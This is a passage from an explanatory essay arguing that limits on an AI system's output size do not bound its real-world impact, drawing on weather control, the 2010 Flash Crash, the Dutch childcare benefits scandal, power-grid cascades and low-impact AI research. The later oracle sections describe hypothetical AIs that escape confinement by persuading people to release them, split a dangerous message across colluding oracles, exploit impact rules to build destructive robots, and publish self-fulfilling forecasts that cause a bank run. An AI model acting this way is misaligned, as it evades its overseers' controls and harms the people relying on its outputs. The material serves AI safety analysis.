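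A three-variable model is far simpler than the atmosphere, and later work has gradually moved toward more realistic conditions. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, avoided extreme events in a larger toy model that the controller could only partly observe. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) introduced a better way to calculate the nudges. The new method kept the three-variable model in one wing with smaller nudges than Miyoshi and Sun's method used at the same forecast length, and it also worked with forecasts too short for theirs.

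In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) then applied this method to an idealised cyclone in a realistic physics-based model. Once an hour for 72 hours, the controller could remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the eye. The goal was to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. They tried six settings, from treating nearly every point around the eye to treating only the few most promising ones. Five weakened the storm to a similar degree, and the one that treated the fewest points failed.

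Sawada and colleagues conclude that treating less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time might be enough, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study. That is still a large intervention. They removed about half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air from a layer 500 metres deep, or roughly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 square kilometres. The simulated controller also had wind measurements every 10 km, accurate to 0.1 metres a second, and each setting was run only once. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that targeting reduces the area needed than that anyone could weaken a real storm.

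### What AI weather models add

AI weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. They take little computing power to run, and a programmer can calculate backwards through them to find how each change in today's air would alter the forecast. This makes finding the most effective small change much faster than it used to be.

Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, used GenCast, an AI weather model, to search for changes in wind and temperature that would reduce the rain forecast for a target area 12 hours later. They tested all 219 cases of extreme rain worldwide in 2022 that passed a fixed threshold. Each search took about eight seconds. The gentlest setting cut the forecast rain by 31% on average and brought 78% of the extreme grid points below the threshold. The strongest cut it by 85% and brought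 all of them below the threshold, but with larger changes elsewhere.

These are changes to a neural network's forecast, and altered inputs can make such a forecast wrong. An existing method for attacking weather models cut the predicted rain by 95%, but in some cases the water vanished from the forecast. With Ueyama and colleagues' method, it fell on neighbouring regions instead. When they fed their input changes into GraphCast, a second AI model, the predicted rain also decreased in examples from India and Brazil, and partly in one from Japan. They did not test the changes in a physics-based model and warn that such a model might damp them out.

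For cyclone tracks, *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used an AI model to compute the fastest-growing small disturbances for twelve cyclones, and found that they also grew rapidly in a physics-based model. Such calculations are usually meant to improve forecasts. Xinhua's *AI-powered system increases accuracy in predicting typhoon tracks* (2026) describes a Chinese system that identifies the disturbances most likely to alter a typhoon's path and builds its set of forecasts around them. In tests on 62 typhoons, it needed 31 forecasts, compared with the 51 used by leading systems, and its advantage was clearest one to five days ahead. A small push would move a storm most in the same places where a small error would most spoil the forecast.

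The timing of a small input can matter as much as its location. Liu, Huang and Lall (2025), in *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, apply nudges of limited size to a simple model of the jet stream that includes seasons. One of their controllers monitors the local Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences grow over a short period from the present state, and acts only when it is unusually high. Each output is therefore amplified more than average. Liu and colleagues suggest that the internal states of AI weather models could eventually be used to decide when to intervene in the real atmosphere.

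Hassanzadeh and colleagues report a serious caveat here: the AI weather models they tested do not show the real butterfly effect. Large disturbances grow in these models much as they do in physics-based models, but tiny ones grow far too slowly. They propose that this happens because the training data leave out small, fast motions. In a toy system, a network trained on such data had a Lyapunov exponent about eight times too small for the large-scale motions. Restoring detail does not easily fix the problem. The version of Pangu-Weather (another AI model) that advances one hour at a time shows much more realistic growth of small disturbances than the version that advances 24 hours at a time, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

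A good forecasting model may still predict the effect of a very small nudge poorly. This limitation is not a dependable safeguard, because models simulate the growth of larger nudges more realistically and forecasts keep improving. *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) reports on a model that might triple the usual two-week limit.

In weather and in other systems, better prediction increases the effect a controller can have under the same output bound. If safety assessors find that a system confined to small outputs can't achieve much, their finding may hold only for the system's current forecasting ability, so a successor with the same M and better forecasts needs a new assessment.

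### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Institutions can also amplify a signal, and financial markets can do so within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. The staffs of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint account that September.

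The account begins with a sale of E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The program limited its output by aiming to sell at 9% of the volume that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Traders use such limits to avoid swamping a market, on the assumption that high volume means plenty of willing buyers.

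The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. By 2:41 they were selling what they had bought, largely to one another. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the total volume, but few of those trades were with buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. E-mini prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

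A rough model shows why the 9% limit gave so little protection. Let V_t be the volume in minute t, B the volume that would have occurred anyway, and k the number of trades that result from each contract the program sells, counting the sale itself. Then

V_t = B + 0.09·k·V_{t−1}.

If k is 1, volume settles about 10% above B. If each contract changes hands five times, it settles 82% above B, and the program sells 82% faster than it would have at volume B. If k exceeds about 11, volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts or something else fails. The product 0.09·k is a loop gain, which control engineers use to judge whether connected systems are stable together. The program kept to its 9%, but the number of contracts that 9% allowed depended on how other traders reacted to its sales.

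At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. By then the disturbance had spread to individual shares. According to the joint account, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values shortly before, some at a penny or $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

How much of this the selling program caused is still disputed. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quotes a statement in which Waddell & Reed said it believed it was one of 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off, and that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. The firm also pointed out that prices rose during part of its sale. But the program was still running during the recovery, so the rise doesn't rule out that its earlier sales contributed to the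 fall.

On its blog, the brokerage Themis Trading blamed the high-frequency traders' "hot potato volume" for the program finishing in 20 minutes. Kirilenko and Kyle, in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of every E-mini transaction on that day and the three days before it. They found that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This does not rule out that they made the fall worse, because a pattern that is harmless on a calm day can do so when few other buyers are left.

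The market was already fragile. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers before the program sent the markets "into shock". US authorities identified another possible cause in 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty.

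Most of these accounts are compatible. They disagree about whether to blame the signal or the amplifier, but the crash required both. In the year before the crash, the same fund manager had sold at least as many contracts in a single day, using people as well as programs and taking price and time into account. That sale took more than five hours, and no crash followed. The size of an order is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows the rule that paces it and the condition of the market.

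Regulators are concerned about similar feedback among AI trading systems. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, warned that AI could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and react alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It also said that a trading model might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. Such a model could help cause stress without exceeding its limit on any order, if it had learned when the market would amplify its trades.

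## Thresholds: when a small difference triggers a large event

Amplification takes time, and even the Flash Crash took several minutes of selling. When a signal crosses a *threshold*, however, the consequence changes at once, because the function from signal to consequence jumps at that point.

Suppose a bank's fraud model gives each account a score from 0 to 1, and the bank freezes any account that scores 0.70 or more. A customer whose account scores 0.69 is unaffected, but one whose account scores 0.71 can't pay the rent. If a freeze counts as a consequence of size 1, a difference of 0.02 in the score produces a difference 50 times as large in the consequence. For scores of 0.699 and 0.701 the ratio is 500, and for 0.6999 and 0.7001 it is 5,000. The ratio has no upper limit because scores on either side of the cut-off can be arbitrarily close together.

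When a threshold triggers the event, tightening the output bound does little to limit the worst case, as in a chaotic system. Suppose noise in the data can move a customer's score by at most M. For a customer just under the cut-off, the worst case is a frozen account whether M is 0.02 or 0.0002. A smaller M reduces the number of customers close enough to the cut-off for noise to freeze their accounts.

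Shrinking the range of the score doesn't reduce its impact if the cut-off shrinks with it. Suppose an engineer divides every score by 100, so that no output exceeds 0.01. The bank would have to move its cut-off to 0.007, or it would never freeze an account. The two customers would then score 0.0069 and 0.0071, and the bank would freeze the same accounts as before.

If the bank left the cut-off at 0.70, the smaller range would prevent every freeze, but it would also effectively switch off the fraud system. An output bound below every threshold therefore does limit the impact, but people can rely on it only if they know where the thresholds are and that they will stay there. In the pumped tank, for example, earlier outputs have already used up part of the distance to the rim. The bank could also remove the jump by lowering the customer's spending limit gradually between scores of 0.60 and 0.80.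 A difference of 0.02 would then change the limit by only a tenth.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in a scandal that brought down the government in January 2021. A score between 0 and 1 played a part. From April 2013 to November 2019, the authority's benefits service used a risk classification model to choose which applications for childcare and housing benefit its staff should check. According to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), the model compared each application with past correct and incorrect ones on several dozen indicators. In principle, staff checked every application that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring applications below that.

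The effective cut-off therefore depended on the other applications. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government analysis, explains that a person's chance of selection is hard to judge from their score alone, because it also depended on everyone else's scores. Where staff work down a ranking, dividing every score by 100 keeps the same people at the top without any change to a cut-off.

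The model affected who faced a check but did not decide entitlement. Selection delayed the payment of a new benefit, while people who had asked to change an existing one kept the old amount until an official had finished the check. The official could not see which indicators had produced the score. About 21% of the childcare applicants the model selected did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4% of all recipients. The model used nationality as an indicator until October 2018, a practice the data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports the fine that followed.

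The worst consequences came from officials' decisions and the rules that applied after an application was selected. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study for which the benefits service's own staff reviewed old files, puts the number of selected applications at nearly 93,000. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them. The law required officials to send a reminder before stopping a benefit for missing information, but only 71 of 221 sampled childcare applicants who had not fully answered a request got one.

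More thresholds applied after the check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authority to reclaim everything a family had received, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, the authority also assumed intent or gross negligence without verifying it, which ruled out repayment in instalments. A parent who owed €3,010 could thus have to repay the whole sum at once, while one who owed €2,990 might have been able to pay monthly. Among applications the model had selected, about 12% of those for childcare benefit ended with a label of intent or gross negligence, against 0.9% of those for housing benefit. The benefits service's study gives the debt threshold as a possible explanation for the difference.

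The same study found no sign that officials treated people more harshly when the model had selected them than when another procedure had. In the childcare samples, 146 of 500 people selected by the model later gained recognition as victims of the scandal, as did 145 of 500 selected for receiving large benefits. This is decent evidence that the score did not make officials harsher, but it can't show that the score was harmless, because everyone in both groups had been checked. The study did not compare them with parents who scored slightly lower and were not checked. The researchers also drew equal numbers from each outcome, such as "stopped" or "reduced", so the samples don't show how often each outcome occurred. The government analysis acknowledges that a higher chance of a check could mean a higher chance of disproportionate harm, since a small error could have large consequences.

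The score influenced whom officials checked, and the rules determined how much harm a check could do. If the rules had let parents correct a form and repay the difference, the same scores would mostly have caused delays. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), from the Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, blames the cabinet, parliament, agencies and courts, which together erased the distinction between mistakes and fraud. It also found that sharing unsubstantiated risk scores made the harm worse. *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (NL Times, 2026) reports that a state advisory body wants the government to stop large-scale profiling of this kind.

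### Cascades

When a transmission line in a power grid carries too much current, protective equipment disconnects it. The current then shifts to the remaining lines and can push them over their limits too.

Suppose five identical lines share a load equally, and each disconnects above 100 megawatts. If each carries 79 and one fails, the other four carry just under 99 each and stay connected. If each carries 81 and one fails, the other four would have to carry just over 101 each, so they all disconnect. A controller that can add at most 2 megawatts to each line can therefore turn the failure of one line into the loss of all five when the lines carry 79, but not when they carry 60.

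On 14 August 2003, a cascading power failure cut off electricity to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to the utility FirstEnergy's network in Ohio.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | Computer failures begin at FirstEnergy |
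| 15:05 to 15:57 | Three of its 345-kilovolt lines fail |
| 15:39 to 16:08 | The 138-kilovolt network in northern Ohio collapses |
| 16:05:57 | Another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis-Star, disconnects |
| 16:08:59 to 16:09:07 | More 345-kilovolt lines in Ohio disconnect |
| 16:10:36 to 16:10:39 | Lines in Michigan disconnect, and Ohio separates from Pennsylvania |
| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
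| 16:10:46 to 16:12 | The Northeast breaks up into electrical islands |

The trouble in Ohio lasted long enough for many phone calls, but what followed was too fast for anyone to intervene by phone. The Northeast separated less than five minutes after the loss of Sammis-Star, and the break-up in Michigan and Pennsylvania happened in the last nine seconds before that separation. The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Some areas had no power for four days.

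OGJ's *Task force* (2004) summarises the causes investigators identified as operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, which grids need to maintain voltage. None of these would suggest a disaster of that size if considered apart from the grid. A cascade also shows a weakness in limits on individual parts, because a line's limit protects that line from damage, but neighbouring lines have to carry its load when it disconnects.

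### States with no way back

Engineers could reconnect the lines after the blackout, but some states are *irreversible*, meaning that the environment can't return from them, or can't at a price anyone would pay. If the tank above the server room overflows for one minute in a year, its level is within limits 99.9998% of the time, but pumping it down a minute later doesn't repair the servers. When a threshold is irreversible, the harm depends on the highest level the state has ever reached, so harm can occur even when the average and final levels are within limits.

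Even a controller with no bias can push a system past such a threshold. If the valve on the half-full pumped tank adds or removes 1 litre each minute based on a coin toss, the expected change in level after 30 days is zero, but there is about a 15% chance that the tank will overflow at some point during that time.

Some one-way states exist only because nobody has provided a way out. After a check, Dutch officials could mark a person for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change to manual review. They did this in 233 of 600 sampled childcare cases that the model had selected, compared with 186 of 600 in the comparison group. Officials asked for new evidence in only 7 of the 233 cases. The service has since deleted all marks more than a year old, so the mark is no longer permanent.

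Deleting a record does not return a home. Amnesty International describes evictions, lost jobs and divorces among the affected families, and the government later offered each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. van Nispen (2024), who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, acknowledged when he presented its report that the harm cannot be repaired in every case. A safety plan that relies on noticing a bad output and correcting it assumes that the state is still recoverable by then. (Some of the impact penalties discussed later try to measure this directly, by counting the states that an agent can no longer reach.)

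### Is one small output harmless?

Most outputs fall nowhere near a threshold, so each one can seem harmless. Moral philosophers have debated a similar question: whether a person does harm by adding a little to a shared harm, for instance by driving or buying cheap clothes. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann, 2014) summarises a 2011 exchange between Shelly Kagan and Julia Nefsky.

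Kagan holds that if many small contributions together cause harm, some of them must trigger it. Imagine a warehouse that orders another lorry-load of 200 boxes each time it has sold 200. A customer who buys one box has no idea how many the warehouse has sold since its last order. She has a 1 in 200 chance of triggering the next lorry. With N for the number of boxes and N·c for the harm that one lorry does,

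expected harm of one purchase = (1/N) × N·c = c.

Of every 200 customers, 199 change nothing and one causes a whole lorry to be sent. Before anyone knows which customer that will be, the expected harm of each purchase is 1/200 of the harm from the whole lorry.

By the same reasoning, the output bound still limits harm to some extent. If the bank's customers are spread evenly over the scores from 0 to 1, raising a random customer's score by 0.02 has a 2% chance of pushing it over the cut-off. If a freeze costs the customer €1,000, the expected harm is €20, and halving the shift halves the expected harm. The gain is therefore finite on average, though not for a customer at 0.69.

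This average holds only if the size and timing of the output are independent of where the threshold lies. Kagan's c describes an output we know very little about. A controller that can identify which customers stand at 0.69 can turn the 2% chance into a certainty. If the warehouse clerk tells a customer that the last lorry came a minute ago, her chance of triggering the next one is practically zero.

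Nefsky replies that some harms have no sharp trigger. The standard example, from Derek Parfit, is a group of torturers who each press a button once. In Spiekermann's version, each press raises the voltage on a victim by 1,000 volts divided by the number of torturers. With enough torturers, the victim can't feel the difference between one level and the next. If harm means felt pain, no single press adds harm, but all the presses together cause agony.

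Spiekermann argues that "feels the same as" need not carry over along a chain, so each level can feel the same as the next even though zero feels different from 1,000 volts. Similarly, people can fail to distinguish each of a long row of colour patches from its neighbour and still see that the two ends differ. This answers the objection that some press must have made a difference because the two extremes feel different. If he is right, no press is the trigger, so we cannot calculate a press's expected effect from a 1-in-N chance of being the trigger.

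Each description fits some cases. Where an institution or a machine applies a cut-off, as the bank and the power grid do, a trigger exists and Kagan's calculation works. Nefsky's cases, which have no trigger, are probably rarer than they look. Spiekermann notes that the damage from one passenger's flight from London to New York seems imperceptible but comes to tens of dollars. But when comfort or trust is lost gradually, there may well be no single step that causes the harm.

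*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) discusses another of Parfit's examples, in which 10,000 people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men. One pint gives each man about a drop, too little for him to feel. Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without itself making the difference between one outcome and another, so she does not conclude that small contributions are pointless. By the same reasoning, an output can contribute to a harm even if removing it would change nothing that anyone notices.

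On Kagan's view, then, a small output is rarely harmless, but its expected harm can be small, and a developer can multiply that figure by the number of outputs to estimate the total. On Nefsky's view, there may be no such figure. Each output in a series that does serious damage can make no difference by itself, so a reviewer who checks outputs one at a time could correctly find that none made a difference and pass them all.

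Spiekermann points out that the puzzle is much easier when one agent performs all the acts, because one can judge the whole pattern, such as a driver's emissions over a year. A company that runs a single AI system is in this position, since it is responsible for every output. The puzzle becomes hard again when thousands of companies each run their own system and each adds an amount too small for anyone to feel.

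## Interpretation: what the number tells others to do

Suppose the technician who looks after the pumped tank has orders to drain it whenever the controller emits exactly 0.5. That output moves only half a litre of water through the valve, but the technician then empties the tank. Outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 move about as much water and don't lead the technician to drain it, so the effect doesn't come from crossing a threshold. The technician is reading the number as a message, and M doesn't limit what people do in response to a message.

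### Size and information

One can measure a message by the number of alternatives it selects from. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N *bits*, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An agent with five permitted actions sends at most about 2.3 bits with each action, and relabelling the actions 0.001 to 0.005 would not change that.

The amount of information a score between 0 and 1 can carry depends on its precision. Rounded to two decimal places, the score has 101 possible values, or just under 7 bits. In the usual 64-bit format, it has about 4.6 quintillion possible values, or 62 bits, which is enough to encode any sequence of 13 letters. Clipping the score to the range from 0 to 1 removes none of this capacity, but rounding removes most of it.

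A language model's text is also a sequence of bounded numbers. Each is an integer that stands for a token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, no integer exceeds 100,000. Each token carries up to 16.6 bits, so a page of 500 tokens carries up to about 8,300. These limits are the same for a recipe and for working instructions for a bomb.

A limit on output bits restricts how many courses of events a system can choose between (at most N for N possible outputs), but not how much those courses differ. If a dam operator opens the floodgates on a 1 and keeps them shut on a 0, a single bit determines whether the valley floods. How much effect the bit has depends on the operator's instructions, which a manager could rewrite overnight.

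### Two coordinates and an asteroid

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, by Stuart Armstrong and Levinstein, describes an example Armstrong devised in which the fate of the planet depends on two numbers. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and an AI supplies the coordinates someone needs to aim a laser that can deflect it.

Suppose the laser swings through 180 degrees in each direction, each coordinate is a number from 0 to 1, and the asteroid is 1 km wide and 10 million km away. An error of one ten-millionth in either coordinate makes the beam miss by about 3 km. Each coordinate needs about 25 bits, so 50 bits determine whether the asteroid hits.

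Armstrong wanted to get useful work out of an AI that loses reward for changing the world. Saving the planet is a very large change, so such an AI would refuse to aim the laser. His solution uses two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice's goal is to output the correct x-coordinate, and Bob's is to output the correct y-coordinate. Each must keep its impact low if the other is switched off, but is indifferent to what happens if the other is on.

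If Bob is off, nobody has the y-coordinate and the laser misses whatever Alice outputs. Giving the correct x-coordinate therefore counts as low impact, so Alice gives it. Bob gives the correct y-coordinate for the same reason. Both are in fact almost certain to be on, so the laser hits. Escaping from her computer still wouldn't count as low impact for Alice, because it would change the world even if Bob were off.

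The scheme depends on what Alice believes. If she expects astronomers to work out the y-coordinate without Bob, she will expect her x-coordinate to save the planet and will withhold it. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the scheme fails for robots that can move around and notice each other. Each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it was on, and its behaviour would become undefined.

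Armstrong later found a more serious flaw. Alice may do anything that would be harmless with Bob off. She could build a robot that outputs the correct x-coordinate if Bob is off and does something destructive if he is on. The robot would be allowed, even though Bob is almost always on. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* describes a similar problem with the concept "if Bob is off, nothing happens; if he is on, a nuclear war starts". It is hard to write a rule that excludes such artificial concepts and keeps the natural ones. Armstrong suggested requiring that even a superintelligent observer of Alice's output could not tell that Bob's status mattered to her, but acknowledged that this idea still had flaws.

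Alice can exploit this flaw only if she can output enough information. The design of a robot doesn't fit into 25 bits, so she can't build one if all she can do is output one coordinate, but she can if she is able to write code or send long messages. This suggests limiting the number of bits directly.

### Oracles with few answers

An *oracle* is an AI that can act only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about one: it is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest reward by escaping, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can say anything will give that answer.

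A *low-bandwidth oracle* has to choose its answer from a list, and the designers leave out every answer that might lead to the oracle's release. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For a longer list, designers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

A short list of possible answers is useful mainly because people can check all of it in advance. Five bits allow 32 answers, and a committee could work out in an afternoon what people would do on receiving each one. Fifty bits allow about a million billion, too many for anyone to check. If the committee judges all 32 correctly, a single answer is safe however clever or hostile the oracle is.

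Repeated questions weaken this guarantee. A yes-or-no oracle consulted once a minute sends 525,600 bits in a year, enough for about 11,000 words of plain text. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that the oracle's reward depend only on its next answer. An oracle whose reward also depended on later answers might give a series of individually safe answers that are dangerous in combination.

Several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose no one trusts a message longer than 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. One option is to ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second. Otherwise, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, which people receive in full when they read the halves together. Checking the 32 possible answers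 for each half separately doesn't prevent this, because the halves can combine in 1,024 ways.

The list also doesn't limit what happens when people act on an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an oracle that names the company whose shares will do best over the next week and earns more reward the higher that company finishes. No company's name will get the oracle released, but investors who hear the name may buy the shares and push up the price, so the oracle partly decides the winner. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where answering doesn't change which answer is best. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, and a short list doesn't help with those.

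### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run this month. Depositors stay calm if the forecast is below 20% and hurry to withdraw their money otherwise.

| Published forecast | What depositors do | Actual chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | stay calm | 2% |
| 10% | stay calm | 2% |
| 50% | withdraw | 95% |
| 95% | withdraw | 95% |

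An AI could accurately forecast either a 2% or a 95% chance that a bank will fail, because people act on the forecast it publishes. The bank will probably survive if the AI publishes 2% and probably fail if it publishes 95%. Either forecast would be well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as forecast, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the AI should publish.

Rewarding a system for accurate forecasts can favour a forecast that causes a bank run. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An accurate forecast q has an average penalty of q(1 − q), which is 0.020 at 2% and 0.048 at 95%. If depositors' reactions would make either forecast accurate, a system that minimises this penalty and can predict those reactions publishes 2%. But if panic made a run 99% likely instead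 of 95%, the penalty for forecasting 99% would be 0.010. The system would then publish 99% and cause the run, because the outcome would be easier to predict.

Other situations have no accurate forecast. Suppose a weak bank has a 60% chance of a run, but a regulator rescues it whenever the published forecast is 20% or more, which cuts the chance to 1%. Publishing 60% then makes the chance 1%, while publishing 1% leaves it at 60%. The 60% forecast is more useful, even though publishing it makes it wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about asking an oracle to identify future risks, where people want self-defeating predictions. It also warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answer may choose words that make the answer come true.

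Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *counterfactual oracle*, avoids this by forecasting a world in which nobody reads the forecast. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the result and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward, so it can gain nothing by influencing them. It would publish 60% for the weak bank, which is the warning the regulator needs.

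An oracle trained this way is less accurate when people react to its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network with this method to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero only when nobody saw its forecasts. If a company would have made 6, the network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. An accurate forecast would be 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

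### Retraining on the results

Developers often respond to changed behaviour by retraining their model on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when repeated retraining converges on a stable model. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The paper's example is a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

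Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. Each round of retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss (a measure of error) on the data that the previous model produced:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_t)

Whether this converges depends on three quantities.

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the population reacts. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most ε·d apart. (The distance between two sets of data is the least average movement that would turn one into the other.)
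- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters change. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply around its minimum, which pins the best model down.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to a single *stable point*, a model that retraining no longer changes. The factor works like the loop gain in the Flash Crash, where trading volume could settle only if each sale led to few enough further trades.

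Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions does not hold, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the warning. In one of their examples, a model outputs a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. With retraining, the output alternates forever between 0 and 1, the two ends of its permitted range, much as forecasts for the weak bank would.

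The condition is easier to meet if part of the population ignores the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the factor shrinks in proportion to the share that reacts, so if half the people never react, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity.

A model that converges under retraining fits outcomes it has helped to cause, and those outcomes may be bad. Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and the bank's response to a forecast adds half of that forecast to the default rate. If the model predicts 10%, the default rate rises to 15%. After retraining, the model predicts 15%, and the rate rises to 17.5%. The gap to the stable point halves each time (with squared error, εβ/γ is exactly 0.5), and the forecasts converge to 20%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but the bank's response to its forecasts has doubled the number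 of defaults. A reviewer who checked only how closely the forecasts matched the default rate would see the model improve with every round.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable point from the *performative optimum*, the model with the lowest loss once its own influence counts. They prove that the two lie close together when the population's sensitivity is low compared with γ. In the lending example they differ noticeably. The stable point has an average squared error of 0.16, while the optimum, a model that always predicts no defaults, has an error of 0.10. The optimum is wrong about one borrower in ten but scores better because its predictions keep interest rates down, which makes borrowers more predictable. Borrowers also benefit here, but only by luck, because the loss measures prediction error. In the bank-run example, the same incentive to make outcomes predictable could favour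 a run.

### A system that only gives probabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to AI agents called the Scientist AI, which is meant to be safe and to output only probabilities. It would learn to explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, and it would have no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

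Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle's answers affect the world through the people who use them, and that a purely predictive AI might choose freely among self-fulfilling prophecies. Their proposal doesn't rely on the range of the output. They suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. A second copy of the AI could also withhold answers that would influence the world improperly, such as by swaying an election.

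LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has since developed the idea. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, while one that takes it into account may have an incentive to make its forecasts come true. The paper proposes asking the system, for many values of q, how likely the event would be if the system answered q. In the bank-run example, the system would report that an answer of 2% leads to a 2% chance, an answer of 50% to a 95% chance, and so on. It would fill in the table above without choosing a row. The paper says that getting accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem.

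Something still has to choose between 2% and 95%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the least committal forecast about the future. If this means the forecast closer to even odds, the rule selects 95%, which causes the run. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead give the choice to separate software that must follow explicit, auditable rules. One acceptable rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which is 2%. If no forecast is consistent, the software can pick the one that comes closest. Using separate software seems better, though it openly gives up neutrality because someone has to decide what counts as harm.

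The same software withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount α or more, compared with publishing nothing. (The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).) Suppose the chance of a run is 2% if no forecast is published. Publishing a forecast of 95% raises that chance to 95%, an increase of 6.8 in log-odds, while publishing a forecast of 2% leaves it unchanged.

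### Keeping the predictor disinterested

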